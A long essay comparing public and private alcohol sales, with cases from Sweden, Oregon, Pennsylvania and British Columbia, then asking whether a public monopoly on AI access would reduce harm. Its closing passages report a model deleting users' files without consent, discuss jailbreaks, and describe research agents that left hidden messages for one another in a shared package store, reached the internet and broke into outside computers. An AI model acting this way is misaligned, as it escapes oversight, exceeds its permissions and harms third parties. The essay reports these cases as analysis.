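Almost a century later, Sweden's Systembolaget had a similar problem in its shops. It decided which drinks to keep in its permanent range largely by how well they sold. Customers could order other drinks but would not see them on the shelves. *Det svenska detaljhandelsmonopolet för alkoholdrycker* (2005), a report by the Swedish competition authority Konkurrensverket, shows how much a place in the range was worth. One vodka sold 1,000 to 2,000 bottles a month until Systembolaget dropped it in August 2003, and between 7 and 48 a month afterwards.

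Suppliers could keep a drink in Systembolaget's range by buying it themselves. In 2002 one supplier bought 12,288 bottles of its own vodka from Systembolaget for 2.8 million kronor. Suppliers recovered the alcohol tax and value-added tax on such purchases, so auditors estimated their real cost at about 10 per cent of the price, or some 280,000 kronor for the vodka. Another supplier launched a wine in February 2002 and bought 65 per cent of the bottles sold that August. The wine entered the permanent range the next month.

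It was not a crime for suppliers to buy their own products, but a cooperative store manager made it easier. Managers could also recommend a drink, display it prominently or pick it for the part of the range that each shop chose for itself. In February 2005, when Systembolaget had about 420 store managers, prosecutors charged 77 current and former managers and deputies with taking bribes. They also charged 15 people from three suppliers. The alleged bribes came to 1.23 million kronor in about 750 payments, including cheques, travel vouchers and trips to wineries in Spain and Hungary.

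Most of the accused managers admitted receiving the money but said it was reimbursement for product samples. The courts mostly rejected this defence, though auditors did match some payments to receipts for samples, so the total may overstate the bribery. In the first trial, the court fined 18 managers and ordered them to repay the bribes, according to The Local, an English-language Swedish news site. Konkurrensverket's *Övervakning av det svenska detaljhandelsmonopolet för alkoholdrycker* (2006) reports that courts convicted 21 of 22 former employees in the next two trials. The Local's *Six convicted over boozy bribes* (2008) describes a later case, in which a court found six employees of the drinks maker Vin & Sprit guilty of paying bribes worth 640,000 kronor. The Swedish state owned Vin & Sprit at the time, so staff at one state company were bribing staff at another.

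The case began in late 2002, when an employee gave Systembolaget's management three lists showing what managers could earn by helping suppliers reach their sales targets, according to The Local. The company found unusually large stocks of certain brands in some shops and went to the police. The 50 accused who still worked there had all left by July 2005. Systembolaget began excluding large purchases from its sales figures, appointed an adviser to whom staff could report wrongdoing anonymously, and cut the number of products each shop could choose for itself to 50. Konkurrensverket noted in December 2006 that prosecutors had brought no charges over conduct after 2003.

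The fraud seems to have had little effect on what Swedes could buy. Systembolaget itself estimated that suppliers' own purchases accounted for about 1 per cent of the drinks that moved up from the order list in 2002. The estimate leaves out other favours, such as a better place on the shelf.

### Rare bourbon in Oregon

Oregon's liquor commission buys all the spirits sold in the state, sets their prices and supplies independently run shops. It charges much less for sought-after whiskeys than shops do in states without a monopoly, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Summary of OLCC Investigation* (2024). So since 2018 it has held lotteries for the right to buy them. In 2022 almost 21,000 people entered for five bottles of 23-year-old Pappy Van Winkle bourbon (Dake, 2025, *Oregon ethics commission rejects $500 fine in Pappy Van Winkle bourbon scandal*).

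Oregon's liquor commission held back some bottles of rare whiskey in case others broke on the way to the shops. This reserve was about as large as the public's supply, according to Willamette Week's *Lawmakers and Top OLCC Officials Benefited From Diversion of Rare Whiskey* (2023). Managers had bottles from the reserve sent to a particular shop and bought them there. They paid the official price, but got the bottles ahead of the public. The director, Steve Marks, admitted buying one bottle for $329.99.

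According to the drinks magazine VinePair, staff had been diverting bottles in this way for more than thirty years when a former employee's emailed complaint in April 2022 set off an internal inquiry. The commission reprimanded six managers and kept them on. The public found out in February 2023, after The Oregonian newspaper obtained the inquiry's report through a records request. The governor then demanded dismissals (VanderHart 2024, *No criminal charges in Oregon liquor diversion scandal*), and all six managers resigned or lost their jobs.

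State prosecutors investigated for 15 months and charged nobody. The liquor commission's records did not show who had bought which bottle, and it had no written rule against the practice. The managers had confessed to their employer under threat of discipline, so a court might have excluded their confessions. Oregon's ethics commission rejected a $500 fine for Marks as too small and later settled on $1,500, according to Daily Fly's *Oregon Ethics Panel Fines Former State Official Over Rare Bourbon Scandal*.

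The liquor commission has since banned staff from setting bottles aside for themselves. It also announced quarterly lotteries and a yearly audit, the television station KGW reported. Pennsylvania had already barred its liquor staff and their households from its liquor lotteries, after a former board member and four executives got first pick of leftover bottles, according to PennLive's *PLCB's high-end liquor lotteries now off limits to its employees and families* (2022).

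Few people lost anything of value in Oregon, but the case shows how a low official price can invite abuse. If the state had charged what collectors would pay, its managers would have had no bargain to take, but the bottles would have gone to the richest buyers, which the lottery was meant to avoid.

### Are private sellers cleaner?

Suppliers also want shelf space at private retailers. Supermarkets in many countries openly charge them for it, and the fee goes to the company. Some suppliers pay secretly. In 2016 a Massachusetts beer distributor, Craft Brewers Guild, paid a $2.6 million fine after regulators found it had paid Boston bars to stock its brands.

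A favour from a monopoly is worth more to a supplier, though. A brewer shut out of one Boston bar can try the next, while the vodka's supplier in Sweden had no other chain of shops to sell through. Central control makes this problem worse if the central buyers are corrupt, as they allegedly were in South Carolina, but it was part of the solution in Sweden, where the corruption was in the shops.

Counting scandals can't show whether public or private sellers are more corrupt, because public bodies face more scrutiny. A private chain could have dealt with Oregon's six managers quietly, since it has no duty to give personnel files to a newspaper. In two of the three cases, however, the exposure started with an insider, and in Oregon that took three decades.

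### The cost of Pennsylvania's shops

Pennsylvania owned and ran every wine and spirits shop in the state, 621 of them in 2005. Based on states with private shops, *Public Monopoly and Economic Efficiency* (Seim and Waldfogel, 2013) estimates that a private system would have had about 1,531.

Seim and Waldfogel used each shop's sales and the population around it to estimate how much people buy at a given price and distance from a shop. They then simulated a private market by adding shops one at a time, each in the most profitable place left, and removing any that lost money, until no new shop could cover its costs.

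For each network they calculated consumer surplus, which is the drink's value to buyers above its price. They then added profit, liquor tax and whatever staff earn above private-sector rates. The table gives the results in millions of dollars a day.

| Network | Shops | Bottles sold a day | Consumer surplus | Profit, tax and extra pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state system | 621 | 256,502 | 10.498 | 0.960 | 11.458 |
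| Private shops, same liquor tax | 1,290 | 301,172 | 10.784 | 0.819 | 11.603 |
| Private shops, liquor tax cut to the average elsewhere | 1,527 | 303,192 | 10.797 | 0.699 | 11.495 |
| State shops in the best locations | 621 | 282,098 | 10.667 | 1.092 | 11.759 |

Private shops would raise the total by $145,000 a day, or 4.6 per cent of what customers spend, if the tax stayed the same. Consumers would gain because more of them would live near a shop. If the state also cut its liquor tax to the average elsewhere, the total would rise by only $37,000 a day, or about 1 per cent of spending.

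These totals leave out the harm that drinking does to other people. The state system sells about 15 per cent fewer bottles than private shops would, and discouraging drinking was one of its original purposes. Yet the table counts a longer drive to a shop as a loss even where it discourages drinking as intended. The $145,000 gain from privatisation works out at about $3.25 for each of the 44,670 extra bottles sold, or only 19 cents a drink for an ordinary bottle of spirits, which holds roughly 17 standard drinks. If each extra bottle did more than $3.25 of harm to people other than the buyer, privatisation would leave Pennsylvania worse off.

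Staff costs are harder to defend on health grounds. The state's shop workers each cost about $43,700 a year, including benefits, compared with about $21,000 in private states, and its shops employed an average of 7.9 people rather than 4.6. A state shop cost $1,110 a day to run, and Seim and Waldfogel estimate that a private one would cost $549.

They count the whole difference as a benefit to staff, so it doesn't reduce the total in the table. That is reasonable for higher pay, which moves money from the treasury to workers, but less so for extra workers, who could have been doing something else. Extra staffing accounts for about $100,000 a day of the difference. If all the extra staffing was waste, the gain from privatising with the tax unchanged would be nearly 8 per cent of spending instead of 4.6. Some of it probably wasn't waste, because Pennsylvania's shops were larger than those in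 neighbouring states.

Another possible remedy is to put the same 621 shops in better places. This would raise the total by about $300,000 a day, twice the gain from privatising (last row of the table). Privatising gains less partly because private owners also choose poor locations, crowding into busy areas where they mostly take customers from one another. In a private network of 621 shops, people in wholly rural areas would live about 8 kilometres farther from a shop than in the best network of that size, compared with about 2 kilometres farther under the state system.

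Politics explains little of the state's poor choice of locations. Districts whose representatives sat on the legislature's liquor committee had only about 0.2 extra shops each. Some of the apparent inefficiency may come from the model, which treats all shops as identical and holds prices fixed.

The small number of shops also doesn't prove that Pennsylvania put health first. A chain with private-sector costs, run only to maximise profit and tax revenue, would have had 492 shops. The best number for consumers and the state together, leaving harm aside, was 1,124. Pennsylvania had 621, much closer to the revenue-maximising number.

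### One markup for every bottle

Pennsylvania also priced its drinks by a rigid rule. For an ordinary 750-millilitre bottle, it added 30 per cent to the wholesale price, then a handling fee of $1.20, then an 18 per cent liquor tax. A bottle that cost the state $8 therefore sold for (8 × 1.30 + 1.20) × 1.18 = $13.69, before sales tax.

In *One Markup to Rule Them All* (2017), Miravete, Seim and Thurk studied sales of 312 spirits in 2003 and 2004 to see who gained from this. They estimated how different groups of customers switched between drinks when prices changed, and worked out distillers' costs by assuming that each distiller set its most profitable wholesale price. They could then predict how customers and distillers would respond to other pricing rules.

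With its 30 per cent markup, the state collected 99.6 per cent of the most it could raise from a single markup on all drinks. The maximum would come from a markup of 23.7 per cent. If the state instead set a separate markup for each drink to raise as much money as possible, its revenue would grow by $24.7 million, or 9.8 per cent. Customers would also gain $9.5 million, because the new markups would push distillers to accept lower margins.

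If the state instead chose markups to benefit customers while keeping its revenue the same, customers would gain $95 million, or 15.4 per cent of their spending on spirits. But much of that gain comes from lower prices and more drinking, and the figure again leaves out harm to others. Miravete and colleagues also modelled markups that would raise enough extra tax to cover the added harm, and found that customers could still gain. Here they assumed that the existing markup exactly covered the harm from drinking, although nobody had set it for that purpose.

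About 16 per cent of customers were better off under the single markup. They tended to be older, poorer and less educated, and were more likely to belong to minorities, because the markup overpriced the drinks that richer people prefer. The markup also favoured small distillers, especially Jacquin, a Philadelphia firm.

A fixed markup has another advantage, which the model doesn't measure. Nobody can bribe officials to change a price they don't control. Setting 312 markups separately would give the agency the sort of discretion that suppliers paid for in Sweden. A 2016 Pennsylvania law gave the agency a little of that discretion by letting it set its own prices for its 150 top wines and 150 top spirits, though by mid-2017 it had done so for only 17 of them, according to Miravete and colleagues.

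Private shops are cheaper to run, but they don't necessarily sell alcohol for less. Prices rose after most of the privatisations that researchers have studied, including Washington's. Seim and Waldfogel found no clear difference between prices in Pennsylvania and in states with private liquor shops, even though Pennsylvania's liquor tax was more than twice the average elsewhere. The high cost of the state's staff therefore probably falls more on the treasury than on customers.

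### How monopolies end

South Carolina's monopoly was unusually short-lived, at 14 years. Washington's lasted 78, and seventeen American states still control at least the wholesale trade. Corruption has rarely ended a state monopoly since South Carolina's. In Oregon, a lobbyist for grocers, who wanted to sell spirits, said the bourbon scandal showed that the system was antiquated (Jefferson Public Radio, 2023), but the monopoly survived.

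Washington State's liquor monopoly ended after a campaign funded largely by a retailer that wanted its business. The warehouse chain Costco gave about $22 million to the campaign for Initiative 1183, which passed in 2011 with about 59 per cent of the vote. Alcohol wholesalers supplied most of the roughly $12 million that opponents spent. Voters had rejected two similar measures a year earlier. The new one barred most convenience stores from selling liquor and promised more money for state and local government.

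A monopoly gives every other large retailer a reason to lobby for its abolition, which qualifies Room's argument that a monopoly removes private lobbyists from the market.

Finland has cut back its alcohol monopoly in stages. In 2018 it raised the strength limit for drinks sold in grocery shops from 4.7 to 5.5 per cent and let the shops sell ready-mixed drinks made with spirits. In June 2024 it raised the limit for fermented drinks such as beer and cider to 8 per cent. WHO presents Finland as a warning to its neighbours. Finland is also opening its online gambling market, which suggests that its politicians now support state monopolies less in general.

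Ontario moved faster, letting convenience stores sell beer, wine, cider and ready-mixed cocktails from September 2024, which opened the trade to as many as 8,500 new outlets. The province agreed to pay the Beer Store, a chain owned by large brewers, up to C$225 million to end a deal that would have delayed the change until 2026. Employees of the provincial liquor monopoly, the LCBO, went on strike for over two weeks in July 2024, partly over the plan, but failed to stop it. The LCBO kept control of bottled spirits and wholesale supply. In March 2025 the province used that control to respond to US tariffs, ordering the LCBO to stop selling American drinks.

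Sweden's monopoly has kept its public support, even after the bribery trials. *Explaining the strong support for the Swedish alcohol retail monopoly* (Olsen, 2019) reports that 78 per cent of Swedes said they trusted Systembolaget in 2019. Olsen works for a Swedish temperance organisation, but the figure comes from a general survey of trust in institutions. People like the service and the wide choice. A 2016 survey found that most Swedes saw their own drinking as harmless or positive but thought alcohol harmed society, and its researchers concluded that many would put up with some inconvenience to protect others.

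Even so, since June 2025 small Swedish producers have been able to sell limited amounts of alcohol to visitors, under a law that runs for six years. WHO expects these farm sales to have little effect on health because the volumes are small. Its main worry is that each exception could weaken Sweden's legal argument that public health requires a monopoly.

Private retail seems politically safer once it exists, because every new shop has an owner who would fight to keep the trade. Governments have hardly ever taken sales back from private shops, though Sweden did so with medium-strength beer in 1977.

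## Does the benefit come from public ownership or from the rules?

A government can limit liquor shops without owning them, by rationing licences, fixing closing times and setting a minimum price. If such rules account for what alcohol monopolies achieved, a regulator could get the same result without running any shops, but rules alone will fall short if ownership matters in its own right.

Most privatisation studies can't settle this, because strict public shops usually gave way to looser private ones. If D is the amount people drink, those studies measure the left side of this equation:

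D(private, loose) − D(public, strict) = [D(private, loose) − D(private, strict)] + [D(private, strict) − D(public, strict)]

The first bracket on the right is the effect of loosening the rules on private shops, and the second is the effect of changing the owner while the rules stay strict. *Privatizing alcohol sales and alcohol consumption* (Her, Giesbrecht and colleagues, 1999) found too few studies with methods good enough to explain why drinking changed after privatisation.

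Conversely, a government could sell a monopoly that promoted sales and impose strict rules on the new owners. If China sold its cigarette company and banned smoking in restaurants in the same year, smoking might fall, and a simple before-and-after study would make the fall look like an effect of privatisation.

### Which rules matter most

*Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* predicted a large rise in drinking if Sweden closed Systembolaget, and it modelled each rule separately. The table covers the scenario in which private liquor stores take over. The shares are calculated from the model's estimates for recorded alcohol and don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. The last column gives results that Gapstur and colleagues reported for similar rules elsewhere.

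| What changes | Assumed change in Sweden | Share of the net rise in drinking | Result of a comparable rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the cheapest drinks | 12.5 to 20.6% lower | 49% | Scotland's minimum price: sales 3% lower after three years |
| Number of shops | Three times as many | 35% | England's strictest local licensing: 5% fewer alcohol-related hospital admissions than with no licensing policy |
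| Days and hours | 44% more hours from Monday to Saturday, plus Sundays | 18% | Earlier bar closing in Australia: 2.9 litres less pure alcohol per person a year |
| Promotion | Half the reverse of an advertising ban | 9% | Broadcast advertising bans in 17 countries: consumption 3.8% lower |
| Average prices | 1.4 to 6.0% higher | −10% | Maryland's 2011 tax rise: sales 3.8% lower |

On these figures, a regulator who kept the lowest prices and the number of shops at their current levels would prevent about five-sixths of the increase. If grocers sold alcohol instead, the same two rules would prevent just over three-quarters of it.

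The limit on shops would have to be tight. In the model, tripling the number of shops increases drinking by more than half as much as letting every grocer sell alcohol, which would add far more shops. The evidence on shop numbers is mixed. Guindon and colleagues describe Canadian studies in which 10 per cent more outlets were associated with 0.7 to 1.9 per cent more drinking, but also a review of ten studies that found little evidence of a strong link.

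The model can't show that ownership is unimportant, because it gives ownership no effect apart from these rules and leaves out differences in age checks.

A monopoly also doesn't automatically use its most powerful rule. Sweden's average alcohol prices are high, but its cheapest drinks cost quite little, and the same researchers recommend that Systembolaget set a minimum price per standard drink.

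A monopoly makes it easier for the government to limit how much each customer buys. Norway's player card can cap a gambler's losses on the state's machines because one company keeps all the accounts. With twenty private sellers, a customer could reach the limit at each one unless the government ran a shared register.

### Lithuania's laws

Lithuania kept its private alcohol sellers but restricted them more tightly. It raised alcohol taxes sharply in 2017, and from January 2018 it banned alcohol advertising, shortened shop hours and raised the minimum purchase age from 18 to 20. Recorded consumption fell from about 13 litres of pure alcohol per person aged 15 and over in 2016 to about 11 in 2018. Consumption had already been falling for several years, so the new laws may explain only part of the drop.

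According to Gapstur and colleagues, studies of national programmes in Lithuania, Estonia, Russia and Thailand suggest that the programmes reduced drinking or slowed its growth. The expert group judged these programmes together with government monopolies, so its verdict of "sufficient evidence" doesn't show whether a monopoly works better than a package of laws.

Lithuania's age limit has worked less well. Shops must ask anyone under 25 for identification. In 2022 researchers sent young adults, all old enough to buy alcohol, into a representative sample of shops. Staff were willing to sell without seeing identification in 107 of 239 attempts, according to *A mystery-shopping study to test enforcement of minimum legal purchasing age*. They were more likely to do so at weekends and when the buyer was the only person in the queue.

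### Public and private shops in British Columbia

British Columbia comes closest to a direct test, because private and government liquor stores operated side by side. Between 2003 and 2008, the number of private stores grew from 727 to 977, while the number of government stores fell from 222 to 199. Private stores' share of all alcohol sold in the province, including in bars and restaurants, rose from 26 to 40 per cent.

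*Changes in per capita alcohol sales during the partial privatization* (Stockwell, Zhao and colleagues, 2009) compared 89 local areas. People bought more alcohol where private owners had a larger share of the liquor stores, even after the researchers adjusted for the total number of stores.

*Impact on alcohol-related mortality* (Stockwell, Zhao and colleagues, 2011), by much the same team, again controlled for the number of stores. It found that a private share ten percentage points higher was associated with about 6 per cent more alcohol-related deaths (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 12 per cent).

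The apparent effect of ownership depends on the statistical method. The main model partly compares different places, and private owners may have opened stores in places where people already drank heavily. Stockwell and colleagues also ran two models based on changes within each area over time. In both, the total number of liquor stores still predicted deaths, but the share that was privately owned did not.

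The researchers preferred their main model because it is more precise, and a statistical test found no significant difference between its results and those of one of the stricter models. That choice is reasonable, but such a test can miss a real difference. The finding that areas with more government stores had fewer deaths, other things being equal, also casts doubt on the main model. Opening a government liquor store is unlikely to save lives, so the finding probably reflects something else about those areas.

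Even a reliable link with private ownership could be partly due to prices and hours. Treno, Ponicki and colleagues (2013), in *Alcohol Outlet Densities and Alcohol Price*, found that private stores charged less on average where there were more of them. This was because they stocked cheaper brands, not because they discounted more. A minimum price could raise the price of those brands whoever owned the shop.

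British Columbia also raised its minimum alcohol prices during these years. *The relationship between minimum alcohol prices, outlet densities* found that a 10 per cent increase in private stores was associated with a 2 per cent increase in deaths due to alcohol. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Canadian study reveals 'immediate, substantial and significant' reductions in alcohol deaths* (2013) reports that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum price was associated with a 32 per cent fall in deaths from causes wholly due to alcohol.

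The fall of 32 per cent is suspiciously large. The Swedish model uses estimates from Saskatchewan in which a 10 per cent rise in the lowest prices cuts purchases by 5 to 14 per cent, depending on the drink, so something else probably contributed to the fall. But Stockwell (2013) also reports that minimum prices had a larger effect on hospital admissions than private stores did. The evidence from British Columbia is therefore stronger for controlling prices and the number of shops than for public ownership.

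### Who checks customers' ages?

Public shops have a clearer advantage in refusing to serve teenagers. For *Old enough for a beer?* (Rossow, Karlsson and Raitasalo, 2008), 18-year-olds who looked younger tried to buy alcohol 290 times in Finland and 170 times in Norway. Staff asked for identification in slightly more than half of the attempts, and the buyers succeeded in 48 per cent. Monopoly shops asked for identification more often and sold to these buyers less often than other shops did, even after the researchers allowed for the salesperson's age and sex and how crowded the shop was.

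Comparing monopoly shops with grocers in the same country is better than comparing countries, because both kinds of shop share a legal system. But the monopolies sell stronger drinks than grocers do, and a cashier might take more care when selling vodka than when selling beer.

In British Columbia, public and private stores both sold the full range of alcohol. Government audits from 2003 found that 63 per cent of public stores complied with the rules, compared with 25 per cent of private ones. The figures come from the Parkland Institute, a Canadian research institute critical of privatisation.

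More recent figures show a wider gap. WHO reports that in 2022 staff asked young-looking test customers for identification 97 per cent of the time at Systembolaget and Alko and 96 per cent at Norway's Vinmonopolet. The most recent rates for countries without retail monopolies were 55 per cent in Lithuania, 28 per cent in the Netherlands and 12 per cent in Slovenia. Some of this gap may come from regular testing, since the Nordic monopolies send in test customers once or twice a year. A regulator could also send them to private shops.

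An experiment in *The role of consumer age and financial profit in vendor compliance* (van Hoof, 2019) helps explain the difference. Test customers tried to buy alcohol 218 times, and each sale would have earned the seller either a small or a large profit. Sellers checked identification in 74 per cent of the low-profit attempts and 26 per cent of the high-profit ones.

This suggests that profit matters more than ownership itself. Cashiers on a fixed wage in a private chain might check customers as carefully as civil servants do, while state shop staff might be less careful if they were paid for each bottle they sold.

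A regulator can try to outweigh the profit with fines. Suppose a shop makes $5 from each illegal sale to a teenager and inspectors catch one such sale in a thousand. The fine must exceed $5,000 for the shop to lose money on these sales. More inspections would allow a smaller fine, but they cost money. In Alberta, which had privatised its shops, an audit in 2002 found only 18 per cent compliance. Later audits found improvement, but the Parkland Institute says the regulator's costs rose too.

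Masson argues in *Time to Modernize the Retail of Alcoholic Beverages in Ontario* that private retailers can enforce age limits as effectively as public ones. That may be true, but in these tests they generally didn't.

Some of what a state shop does is also hard to achieve through licence conditions. Systembolaget's larger stores keep a trolley near the till where customers can leave bottles they have decided not to buy. A regulator could require private shops to provide one, but their owners would have an incentive to keep it out of sight. Whether the trolley reduces drinking is unknown.

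### Who lobbies to loosen the rules?

The designers of the Swedish model accept that laws could in theory prevent the harm from privatisation, but doubt that this would work in practice, because private markets contain more companies that lobby effectively against restrictions. Scotland's parliament voted for a minimum alcohol price in 2012, but legal challenges led by the industry delayed it for six years. A government with a monopoly can change the prices in its own shops with little delay.

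Alberta's experience supports the same conclusion. Between 1995 and 2013, the provincial liquor authority's share of alcohol spending fell in all but two years. Privatisation had created a compact group of retailers with money at stake, and the Johnson Shoyama Graduate School of Public Policy's *Assessing the Privatization of Retail Alcohol Sales* attributes the decline to their lobbying and to the way the province had set its markup.

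State sellers lobby too, sometimes with better access to government than private companies have. China Tobacco's executives sat in the delegation that negotiated the WHO tobacco treaty, and the head of Thailand's tobacco company argued publicly against a single cigarette tax rate. Systembolaget has no sales target, but it does have an interest in its own survival, and it funded some of the research on what would happen without it. A monopoly's rules can also change. Finland's parliament allowed grocers to sell stronger drinks in 1969, and again in 2018 and 2024.

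So the lobbying argument supports removing the seller's reason to want more sales. Public ownership can do that, and largely has at Systembolaget, but in China it gave the seller more reason to want them. This fits the view that the conflict between owning a seller and regulating it depends on institutions.

### A tobacco seller without a profit motive

Tobacco researchers have tried to design such a seller from scratch. In 2003 the Australian researcher Ron Borland proposed a "regulated market model", in which private companies would go on making cigarettes but could sell them only to a public agency. The agency would have a duty to reduce harm. It would choose what to buy, supply the shops and control all marketing, so manufacturers could not market to smokers directly. Manufacturers would compete for the agency's orders, so it could reward those that made less harmful products.

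Callard, Thompson and Collishaw (2005), in *Curing the Addiction to Profits*, wanted to remove profit from manufacturing as well. Collishaw had handled Canada's tobacco bill as a civil servant in 1987, when the industry organised a flood of letters that looked like spontaneous protests, and parliament weakened the proposed advertising ban. In their view, company law obliges tobacco firms to put profit first, so shaming them is pointless. They proposed that Canada buy the firms, at a cost they put at no more than C$15 billion, and hand the business to one of three kinds of body:

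- A private non-profit association would be the only manufacturer and importer. A separate foundation would handle the money, and the government would monitor progress against targets set by law.
- A state-owned supply agency would have the same exclusive rights and aim for almost no smoking by 2030. A separate state board would set its yearly sales targets and pay it bonuses.
- A licensing commission would control the whole supply chain and decide where to allow competition, but only among non-profit bodies. It would have to cut the share of people who smoke to 15 per cent in five years, 10 per cent in ten and 5 per cent in fifteen. If it missed a target by more than one percentage point, the government would have to set up a judicial inquiry.

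The Gothenburg system tried to ensure that sellers gained nothing from selling more. The state-owned agency's pay scheme goes further and would reward the agency for selling less. The agency would keep its revenue only up to the year's sales target, and anything above that would go to the board. If sales fell below the target, the agency would earn larger bonuses, some of which could go to staff, so employees could gain when people smoked less.

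They could also gain when smokers switched to smuggled cigarettes, because legal sales would fall then too. Callard and colleagues give the agency a duty to minimise contraband, but a target based on how many people smoke, like the licensing commission's, would be safer. The commission's own weakness is that any surplus from cigarette sales would still go to the treasury, even though governments would give up tobacco taxes to avoid a conflict of interest.

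No country has tried Borland's model or any of these three in full. Japan Tobacco doesn't serve as a test of them, since Callard and colleagues describe it as a partly state-owned company that behaves just like its private competitors.

*How to eliminate the tobacco industry* (Bates, 2026) proposes leaving the companies private and using taxes and rules to favour products that don't burn tobacco, so that firms could earn more by moving smokers away from cigarettes. Philip Morris International already gets about 42 per cent of its revenue from such products. Bates also warns that driving out legal suppliers can leave the trade to criminals, and cites official Australian estimates that illicit tobacco makes up 50 to 60 per cent of that country's market.

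Bates and Callard's team agree that companies follow their incentives, but disagree about whether law can reverse those incentives while shareholders still expect a profit. Bates's plan is more plausible where companies can sell a much safer product instead, so it offers little help with slot machines or vodka.

### How to separate ownership from rules

Testing this would need public and private shops working under the same rules. Suppose a province has 100 towns, each with one government liquor store. The province chooses 50 of the stores by lottery and transfers them to private owners, who must keep the same opening hours, product range, minimum prices and limits on advertising. Researchers then compare alcohol purchases, age checks and hospital admissions in the two groups of towns for several years. The difference between the groups estimates the effect of ownership alone, which is the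 second bracket in the equation above.

Researchers should draw the lottery by town, because customers could easily walk from a public shop to a nearby private one. They could also pay half of the managers in each group a share of the profit and the rest a fixed salary, to separate the effect of profit from that of ownership. Later they could relax the rules in some towns and see whether private shops took more advantage of the change than public ones.

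This trial would not measure the effect of lobbying, because all 100 towns have the same legislature. To measure it, researchers would have to follow many states or provinces that began with similar rules but different owners, and record over decades which ones loosened the rules and who had asked for the change.

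## Would a public monopoly on access to AI reduce harm as alcohol monopolies did?

A public monopoly on access to frontier AI might reduce some everyday harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but it would do little about the worst harms unless it also screened its users. Alcohol monopolies reduce harm by lowering average consumption, and a monopoly on AI access could work this way only on harms that rise and fall with total use. Nobody has tried one, so we can only predict its effects by reasoning from how each harm comes about.

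### Which AI harms grow with use?

Of the harms AI might cause, dependence is the most similar to those of drinking. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to it. If 30 per cent of users left and the share stayed the same, about 360,000 fewer people would show these signs. The share might fall too if the remaining users spent less time chatting, as total consumption theory would predict.

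That theory is untested for chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people, and those who used the chatbot most each day reported more loneliness and dependence. But participants chose how long to chat, so some may have chatted more because they were already lonely.

Accidents also increase with use. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a model that erased users' files and databases without their consent. Giving such a model 30 per cent fewer tasks should cut file losses by about 30 per cent, but it would also cut the useful work by 30 per cent.

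Fraud depends on how much criminals use AI, but a higher price would deter only the least profitable scams. Suppose one message in 10,000 earns a scammer $1,000, so the average message earns 10 cents. One of the strongest models available costs $40 per million output tokens (fragments of words), according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A 200-token message therefore costs 0.8 cents to write, so the price would have to rise more than twelvefold before the scam lost money.

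| Harm | What it mainly depends on | Would 30 per cent less use help? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Number of users and time spent | Probably |
| Accidents such as deleted files | Number of tasks | Yes, but useful work falls as much |
| Fraud | Criminals' use and profits | A little |
| A single catastrophic misuse | Whether any one person succeeds | Only if the risk was already low |
| Accidents in training and testing | How the developer works | No |

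### When one disaster is enough

Suppose each of n users independently has a small chance p of using AI to cause a catastrophe, such as an epidemic from an engineered virus. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

Here np is the expected number of catastrophes. The table shows what happens if 30 per cent of users leave.

| Expected catastrophes at first (np) | Chance of at least one | Chance after 30 per cent of users leave |
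|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 97.0% |

Losing 30 per cent of users cuts the chance of at least one catastrophe by almost 30 per cent when the risk is low, but hardly changes it when the risk is high. The expected number of catastrophes still falls by 30 per cent. A fall from 5 to 3.5 would be well worth having if society could recover from each one, but worth very little if the first couldn't be undone. A monopoly would have to turn away about 98 per cent of its users to bring the chance in the bottom row below 10 per cent, though nobody knows np for any real model.

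The formula also overstates the benefit of restricting access, because it treats all users as equally dangerous. Suppose that only 1,000 out of 10 million users want to cause a disaster and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of managing it, so np is again 5. High prices or short hours would mostly drive away harmless casual users. If the 1,000 all stayed, the chance of a disaster would still be 99.3 per cent, however many others left.

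A check that stopped 99 per cent of the 1,000 would cut the chance to about 5 per cent. But if it also wrongly refused 1 per cent of everyone else, about 100,000 harmless people would lose access. Screening for rare offenders nearly always has this problem, which is a good reason to screen people only for access to the few capabilities that could cause a disaster.

A seller can also reduce p by limiting what the model will do. If the seller kept out 90 per cent of dangerous users and blocked 90 per cent of attempts by the rest, np would fall from 5 to 0.05. That assumes the two defences fail independently, and they probably don't, since a person who can forge an identity may also be good at getting round filters.

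A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no developer could currently prevent all jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find one that worked on a wide range of requests. If that person published it, p would rise for every user at once.

### What scarcity would cost

An AI monopoly that kept its product scarce would inconvenience customers, as a liquor monopoly does, but it would also hold up people's work, some of which protects others. For example, everyone who uses a bank is safer if the bank finds the flaws in its software before criminals do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could check their own software. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious security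 flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Raising the price of AI would probably affect the wrong people. Heavy drinkers buy a lot of the cheapest alcohol, so a minimum price affects them most. The heaviest users of frontier AI are probably companies and programmers who leave it working all day. Someone who spends every evening talking to a chatbot uses far less computation and would hardly notice a higher price per token.

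Several of the alcohol monopoly's other tools have no equivalent for AI. Anyone with a phone can use AI, so there are no outlets to limit, and a Sunday closure would mostly delay work until Monday. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI systems "infinitely scalable and replicable". Running a model still takes chips and electricity, but copying one costs almost nothing. A thief could run a copied model on as many chips as he could get, whereas he could sell a stolen case of vodka only once. Users can also turn to free models, which Schneier and Sanders say are only a few months behind the best.

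### Harm before any sale

Unlike vodka in a warehouse, an AI model can do harm before customers have access to it. In 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still training and testing them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a break-in carried out mainly by a research model the company never intended to release. In May and June, OpenAI was training several such models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. They were supposed to work separately but began leaving one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and later used the store to reach the internet. In July, after the store crashed, OpenAI's security team rebuilt it without realising what the messages meant. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

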